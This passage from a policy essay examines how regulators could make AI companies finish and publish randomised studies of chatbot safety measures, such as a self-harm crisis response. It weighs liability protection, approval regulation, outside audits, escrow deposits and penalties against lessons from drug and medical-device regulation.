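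**Liability protection** reduces a company's incentive to avoid learning a study's answer. Legislatures can grant it, although courts decide how far it reaches. Suppose a study has a 40% chance of a bad result, which would bring $40 million in legal costs. The expected cost of $16 million exceeds the $9 million that the answer is worth to the company, so the company would refuse even a free study. If the law halved those legal costs for companies that ran an approved study and published it, the expected cost would fall to $8 million, and the company would accept a free study but still wouldn't pay $20 million for one.

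Lawmakers are mostly moving towards more liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and SAFE AI would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Neither proposal conflicts with legal protection for research, and a company that fears lawsuits has more reason to want that protection. But the protection could deprive injured people of compensation. A reasonable limit would be to protect the company from liability for running the trial, but not for keeping a measure in use after the trial has shown that it causes harm.

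**Insurance terms** are the weakest of the five for now. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that hadn't done a study, or offer a discount to one that had. But if a $50 million policy cost 5% a year, the company would pay $7.5 million over three years, so even free insurance would save it less than the $11 million. Large developers can also go without insurance. A law making it compulsory would give insurers more leverage, though they would still care only about harm that leads to claims.

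Release permission and renewal therefore seem to be the best substitutes for a payer, and procurement the one available soonest. Liability protection is a useful addition where the main obstacle is fear of what a study would find.

### Whether approval suits AI

The strongest powers to require a study all resemble drug approval, which may be a poor fit for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, and Ezell examine "approval regulation", where a company must run required experiments before the government licenses its product. They argue that simply copying the FDA's system would fail for several reasons, though they don't reject approval regulation outright.

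Regulators have to know what they are approving, but a model, unlike a drug, may gain new tools, receive further training or become part of another company's product. It is also unclear who should be responsible for the result when one company builds the model and another runs the chatbot.

Bills have begun to address this by defining which changes matter. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", such as "adding a new feature", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It would leave the detailed criteria to regulation. Hill and colleagues propose tying guidance to a version, configuration and use. The objection is also weaker when a regulator judges a safety measure instead of a whole model. "This response, shown to these flagged users, reduces hospital treatment" is a narrow claim, and a regulator can list the changes that would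 require reviewing it again.

Carpenter and Ezell's point about deep uncertainty is harder to answer. A drug trial works because researchers can say beforehand which benefits and side effects they will count. With advanced AI, nobody can list all the serious harms or estimate their odds, so a company could pass every required experiment and still release something disastrous. Advocates of approval argue that this same uncertainty is a reason to make the company justify a release before exposing the public to it. But that argument doesn't specify what evidence the company would need, and a regulator without a workable standard might approve everything or nothing. For self-harm or fraud, the standard could be a randomised comparison. For mass-casualty attacks, it would have to be tests by skilled attackers, and the regulator should not describe a pass as proof of safety.

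Risk can also spread beyond the user. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient, who agreed to take it, although antibiotic-resistant bacteria can infect people who never took the drug. A fraudster's chatbot harms people who never used it, and a developer can't recall model files that strangers have copied. A trial that follows only users will miss such harm, which is a good reason not to rely on drug-style trials alone. The same problem is a weaker argument against requiring permission, because a regulator would want to prevent irreversible harm in advance.

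The main argument for requiring approval before sale is that it produces evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made this point in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Drug companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell their drugs without them, and the FDA's demands have built up a body of knowledge that no company would have paid for alone. AI Now therefore recommends designing AI regulation to generate information as well as to keep out dangerous products. An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also aimed to do both. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), it would have required developers to meet safety criteria before selling an advanced system, and the results of the government's testing programme would have informed later rules.

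Voluntary schemes don't supply that incentive. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and dozens of other signatories argued that companies' promises of transparency reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and called for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said more mildly that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

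Much of this disagreement is about timing. Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to learn from lighter rules and better testing methods before they build an approval system. AI Now's argument implies that regulators will learn slowly until companies need something from them. The free-rider problem supports AI Now's argument, since no current rule on advanced AI requires the crisis study. But the FDA's record suggests that approval would help only so much, because the agency is good at getting trials done before a sale and much worse at getting them done afterwards, when deployment evidence has to be collected.

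Approval could also slow down repairs. OpenAI reversed its harmful GPT-4o update in about a week, but the reversal might have taken longer if a regulator had to approve every change. A company with a better crisis response might also leave the old one in place to avoid the paperwork. A sensible approval rule would let companies make urgent safety fixes at once and report them afterwards. It would also need to limit what counts as urgent, or companies could use the exception to avoid testing new measures.

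## Writing a condition that will be met

A regulator that can require the crisis study still has to write down what the company must do and what will happen if it doesn't. Several such conditions in medicine failed because nobody had settled an important point at the start. The draft below has ten clauses and counts months from the day the first person joins the study.

| Clause | What the company agrees to | Medical failure it guards against |
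|---|---|---|
| Claim | Among flagged users, the new response lowers the share who receive hospital treatment for self-harm within 90 days from 1% to 0.9% | Heart drugs that corrected patients' heartbeats but raised their risk of death |
| System version | The condition covers the response and detector in an attached specification, and the company reports every change on an attached list | NICE's draft plan for AI products, which lets companies decide which changes matter |
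| Comparator | An outside body assigns half the participants at random to the existing response | The British multiple sclerosis scheme, which relied on Canadian records from decades earlier |
| Enrolment before release | 33,000 people join before the company releases the response to everyone | Makena's trial, which struggled to recruit Americans once doctors could prescribe the drug |
| Data access | The outside body obtains hospital records for every participant, so nobody has to return a form | The breast implant study that had three-year data from only 21% of its participants |
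| Independent analyst | The regulator appoints an analyst, who publishes the analysis plan before enrolment starts | The defence of Makena based on 87 women selected after the results were in |
| Milestones | All 296,000 people join by month 18, the analyst reports by month 24, and the company publishes enrolment figures monthly | Confirmatory drug trials, more than half of which missed their deadlines |
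| Publication | The analyst publishes the result by month 26, whatever it is | Medicare's studies, a third of which finished without a publication |
| Decision rule | Everyone signs a rule for each possible result before enrolment starts | European device schemes, almost none of which had such a rule |
| End date | At month 30 the condition ends, and without a result the company loses its deposit and all credit for the response | Medicare's home oxygen condition, which lasted ten years without a study |

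The claim is about injuries because an easier target can be badly misleading. ICER's *Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2021) describes three drugs that the FDA approved for heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A later trial found that patients on such drugs were nearly three times as likely to die as patients on placebo. Estimates put the excess deaths at more than 50,000.

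If the enrolment clause required full enrolment before release, as the FDA can in difficult cases, the company would have to withhold the response for 18 months from the 800,000 flagged users a year who are outside the study. The company estimates that this would lead to about 530 extra episodes of self-harm, compared with about 60 if it waited two months for the first 33,000 participants to enrol. Two months would be long enough to show that consent, random assignment and record linkage all work. The company can release the response before enrolment is complete because, unlike a drug company, it controls who gets it.

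Robles points out in *The Accelerated Approval Program* that companies that start their trials before approval may simply be more diligent, so forcing the others to start early might do less to get trials finished on time than past figures suggest.

The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) suggests tracking the share of expected outcomes that a trial has recorded. In the crisis study, about 700 hospital cases are expected among the first 74,000 participants. If there are only 350, the study will need about twice as many people, and it is better to find this out in month 8 than in month 24. The contract should list the few acceptable reasons for an extension, including a low case count and late hospital data. An outside panel should decide whether a reason applies.

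Until the analyst reports, the company may say it is testing the response, but not that the response reduces self-harm. Germany had looser rules for health apps. According to heise online's *Insurers critique high costs and low benefits of prescription apps*, insurers found the six most expensive apps all had provisional listings. Two of them later lost their listings because nobody could prove a benefit.

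### Who may see the data

The analyst needs far more access than the company would give the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit for leading AI companies. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and the last column applies the levels to the crisis study.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | What it could catch in the crisis study |
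|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks, with queries to the system and a little internal information | $300,000–600,000 | A response that plainly differs from its description |
| 2 | Months, with internal documents, sample logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Careless assignment, or a different version in actual use |
| 3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most attempts to hide a problem |
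| 4 | Continuous, with checks on hardware and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate, well-funded deception |

The second level seems right for the crisis study. It would add about 5% to the $20 million cost, and its auditors confirm that the system they examine is the one the public uses. They could open test accounts in both groups and check which response each account gets, without reading users' conversations. Audits at this level can't reliably detect sophisticated fraud, but the study's design makes fraud harder, because an outside body assigns users to the groups and the injury data come from hospital records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

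The analyst works only with the coded records that the linking body supplies. During the study, the safety committee sees results for each group, but the company sees only totals, so that it can't tell whether the results will be unfavorable. After publication, other researchers should be able to apply to repeat the analysis in the same secure system.

Financial ties can also compromise an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the company, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between the auditor and the company. In other professions, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can threaten its independence, though they doubt that AI auditing has enough clients for that limit. For the third level, they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. They leave open who would pay, but the regulator-controlled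 account suggested earlier would work.

They also recommend a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason. If the chatbot company withheld its assignment records, the regulator would treat the claim as unproven and the study as unfinished.

### What follows from each result

Chance typically moves the difference between the two groups by about 53 hospital cases, so the contract can treat a difference of 104 or more as clear.

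| Result with the new response | What happens to the response | What the company may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear benefit: at least 104 fewer cases | Everyone gets it, including the holdout group | This version reduces hospital-treated self-harm |
| Clear harm: at least 104 more cases | The company restores the old response within a week and proposes a replacement within 90 days | No benefit |
| Inconclusive: anything in between | The company keeps it if there were at least 35 fewer cases, and otherwise restores the old response | Only that the study was inconclusive |

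The third row matters because, on the company's own estimates, the chance of an inconclusive result is about 44%. If the response works as hoped, the study will show a clear benefit four times in five. If it causes 400 extra injuries a year, the study will show clear harm only about one time in five, and nearly all the other results will be inconclusive. A rule that kept every measure until a study proved it harmful would therefore keep most measures that do this much harm. The threshold of 35 cases comes from the earlier calculation of when keeping the response is the better bet.

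The company gets its deposit back after any of the three results, because the deposit is meant to make it finish the study. Losing the deposit after a bad result would give the company another reason to avoid finding out the answer. But if the result is inconclusive because the company enrolled too few people, the study counts as unfinished and the company loses the deposit.

### The gain from never finishing

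Suppose a bad result would cost the company $30 million in legal claims and lost trade, and the chance of one is 40%. A company that never finishes the study saves its price and avoids that risk:

$20 million + 0.4 × $30 million = $32 million

The company also gives up an answer worth up to $9 million to it, but a regulator setting a penalty should be cautious and use the higher figure. If the regulator enforces the penalty only half the time, the penalty F has to satisfy

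0.5 × F > $32 million, so F > $64 million

If it enforces the penalty one time in ten, F has to exceed $320 million. The FDA issued no fines for late studies in its first ten years with the power to impose them, and at that rate no fine would be large enough.

Escrow is money that a third party holds until someone meets a condition. Before releasing the response, the company would pay $40 million into an account. Half would pay for the study in stages, and the other half would be a bond that the company gets back when the analyst publishes. If there is no result by month 30, the company loses whatever is left. Finishing costs the company $32 million on average, and doing nothing costs it $40 million times the chance that this rule is enforced. The deposit is therefore large enough to make finishing cheaper than doing nothing if that chance is above 80%.

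As with a fine, the deposit would have to exceed $64 million if the company forfeited it only half the time. Escrow helps because it makes enforcement more likely. A regulator has to decide to impose a fine and then defend it in court, whereas the company loses its deposit unless someone decides to stop the forfeiture. The money is also still available if the company goes bankrupt.

The $20 million deposit may be too small to stop a company from burying a bad result near the end of the study. The $12 million for legal risk is an average estimated before anyone has seen the data. A company that learned its result was bad would face a certain loss of $30 million unless it buried the result, so it would rather forfeit the deposit. A deposit above $30 million would solve this, but it is cheaper to keep the company from seeing the results early and to give the analyst the right to publish them.

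A smaller penalty is enough to deter delay. Putting off $32 million in costs for a year is worth about $3.2 million to a company that can earn 10% on its money. Automatically deducting $10,000 a day from the bond, or $3.65 million a year, would slightly outweigh that gain.

Tying up the $20 million bond in escrow for 26 months would also cost the company about $2.6 million if it could earn six percentage points more elsewhere. If five companies split the price of the study, each would pay $4 million, but each would still have $12 million of legal risk to avoid, so each would have to deposit about $20 million.

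### Where the penalty should fall

If a drug company misses its deadline, the FDA can threaten to withdraw the drug. The same threat makes little sense for a safety measure. By the company's estimates, switching off the crisis response because its study is late would lead to an average of 440 extra episodes of self-harm a year. It would also save the company the $10 million a year it spends running the response.

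The penalty should therefore be the loss of something the company wants, such as permission to expand the product or credit for the safety measure. A company that loses credit can't advertise the measure, rely on it in a risk assessment or use it to show that a legal duty has been met. Robles makes a similar argument about drugs. He would leave the drug on sale but end the company's protection from competitors, because patients shouldn't suffer for a company's delay.

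| Sanction | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on users | Costs a company growing by 10% a year about $50 million in annual profit | Costs a shrinking company nothing, and may send people to a worse chatbot |
| Replacement measure | Users stay protected while the company pays for something better supported | Often nobody has a better-supported measure |
| Public label | Cheap and immediate | Few people change their behaviour because of it |
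| Fine | Can be as large as the law allows | The regulator has to impose it and win in court |
| Escrow | Takes effect without a new decision | Ties up money, which is hardest on small firms |

The label belongs in advertisements and in documents for schools and employers rather than in the product itself, where a warning that the response is unproven could discourage someone in crisis from calling the helpline it recommends. ICER considered a yellow triangle or grey box for drugs with accelerated approval, but expected a limited effect because insurers and specialists mostly know a drug's status already. It also cites a study in which 73% of promotional materials for such drugs disclosed that status, but readers needed at least high-school reading skills to understand the accompanying information.

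Escrow and the loss of credit seem to be the best standard penalties. A cap on new users is a sensible next step against a company that keeps refusing to hand over data, because existing users would keep the chatbot and its protections. A replacement is most useful after a finding of clear harm, when the company has to change the response anyway.

### Threats that weaken as a product grows

A regulator might prefer a simpler threat, such as suspending the whole chatbot until the company finishes the study. Suppose each user values the chatbot at $5 a month. When it has 1 million users, a month's suspension costs them $5 million, which could be worth paying for a study worth up to $180 million to the users of all five chatbots. Once it has 50 million users, the suspension costs them $250 million, and the company knows that no sensible regulator would impose that loss for an answer worth at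 most $180 million.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse this problem with a formal model. A regulator approves an activity, learns how harmful it is, and then decides whether to reverse the approval. If the activity does harm h a year for n more years and reversing it costs k, the regulator reverses it only when

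n × h > k

The regulator will therefore tolerate some activities that it would have blocked if it had known the truth at the start. The company has a reason to make k larger than it should be. The paper suggests that Facebook did this when it began integrating WhatsApp with its own platform, which would make a court-ordered separation more expensive.

A chatbot company could do something similar by building its new crisis response so deeply into the model that nobody could remove it. The holdout group provides some protection, because the company has to keep the old response working for half the participants. The contract should also require the company to show every few months that it can switch everyone back within a day.

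The FDA ran into this problem with midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. In 2010, 14 years after approving it, the agency proposed to withdraw the drug because the company hadn't done the required studies. Patients and medical societies objected, and the FDA backed down. ICER reports that midodrine was still on sale without full approval 24 years after it was first approved.

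Automatic consequences can help because nobody has to make an unpopular decision at the end. This is probably why Germany has managed to remove unproven health apps. Companies still used the time available. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track* found that a third of the apps that became permanent took exactly two years to do so, the longest period the law allows.

Robles argues that automatic expiry could backfire for drugs. A proposed American law would have ended an accelerated approval after a fixed time unless the FDA confirmed that the drug should stay approved. But a late trial isn't evidence that a drug doesn't work, so the FDA would probably let the drug stay. Robles calls automatic expiry a "non-credible threat" for this reason, and adds that even a small risk of it might put companies off applying. ICER notes that some trials need extensions for good scientific reasons.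 If the rule allows extensions, the regulator faces the same pressure as before, and if it doesn't, patients may lose a good drug.

These objections are strong when expiry takes away something people depend on, but much weaker when the company loses a deposit and the right to advertise, because no user will protest about that. An automatic penalty should be one that the regulator will still be willing to let take effect when it falls due.

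### Could conditions make users less safe?

The most direct objection to conditions is that they delay useful measures. On the company's estimates, the two-month wait before general release leads to about 60 more episodes of self-harm, so urgent repairs should be exempt from the wait.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) gives the objection some theoretical support. In its model, a regulator should set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal when a good product would bring large benefits to people other than its maker, because strict standards would discourage the maker from testing it at all. The crisis response fits that description, since the company captures only about a quarter of its value. But the model assumes that evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost once a product is on the market, whereas the crisis study costs $20 million and won't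 happen unless someone arranges it. The regulator should therefore be lenient about the evidence a company needs before launch but strict about finishing the study.

A more serious worry is that companies will stop adding safety measures. A company that adds the new response takes on $32 million in study costs and legal risk, while a company that keeps its old response pays nothing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that the prospect of a later review can lead a company to abandon an activity that would have been profitable and good for society.

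The best answer is to attach the duty to the product, so that a company whose chatbot flags more than, say, 500,000 users a year would have to provide evidence about how the chatbot responds to them, whether its response is new, old or nonexistent. A company couldn't then avoid the study by doing less. Smaller companies could add measures freely, provided they didn't claim a proven benefit. A small company could therefore run a harmful measure for years without anyone finding out, but a study of so few users would be unlikely to detect the harm anyway.

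A condition with ten clauses also takes a lot of work. Federici and colleagues cite a review which found that European countries had moved from conditional payment towards simple price deals because conditional payment was complex and burdensome. A regulator should save the full condition for the few measures where the answer is worth more than the study costs, and ask for much less for the rest.

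The remaining objection is that conditions reward whatever is easy to test. A company can randomise a helpline message and count injuries within 90 days, but it can't do the same for a change meant to prevent emotional dependence over several years, or for a classifier against biological weapons. If credit goes only to measures with a successful trial, companies will move money towards preventing short-term harms that hospitals record.

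Regulators can limit this by choosing the harms first and setting a suitable standard of evidence for each. For the weapons classifier, the claim could be about how often skilled testers fail, with the same rules on independent analysis, publication and deadlines. For emotional dependence, the regulator might accept a smaller study that follows people for three years. It should also treat an untested measure as unproven and never order a company to remove one just because nobody can test it. Even so, companies will probably prefer measures that can produce a clear result within two years, so some public research money should go to the harms they neglect.
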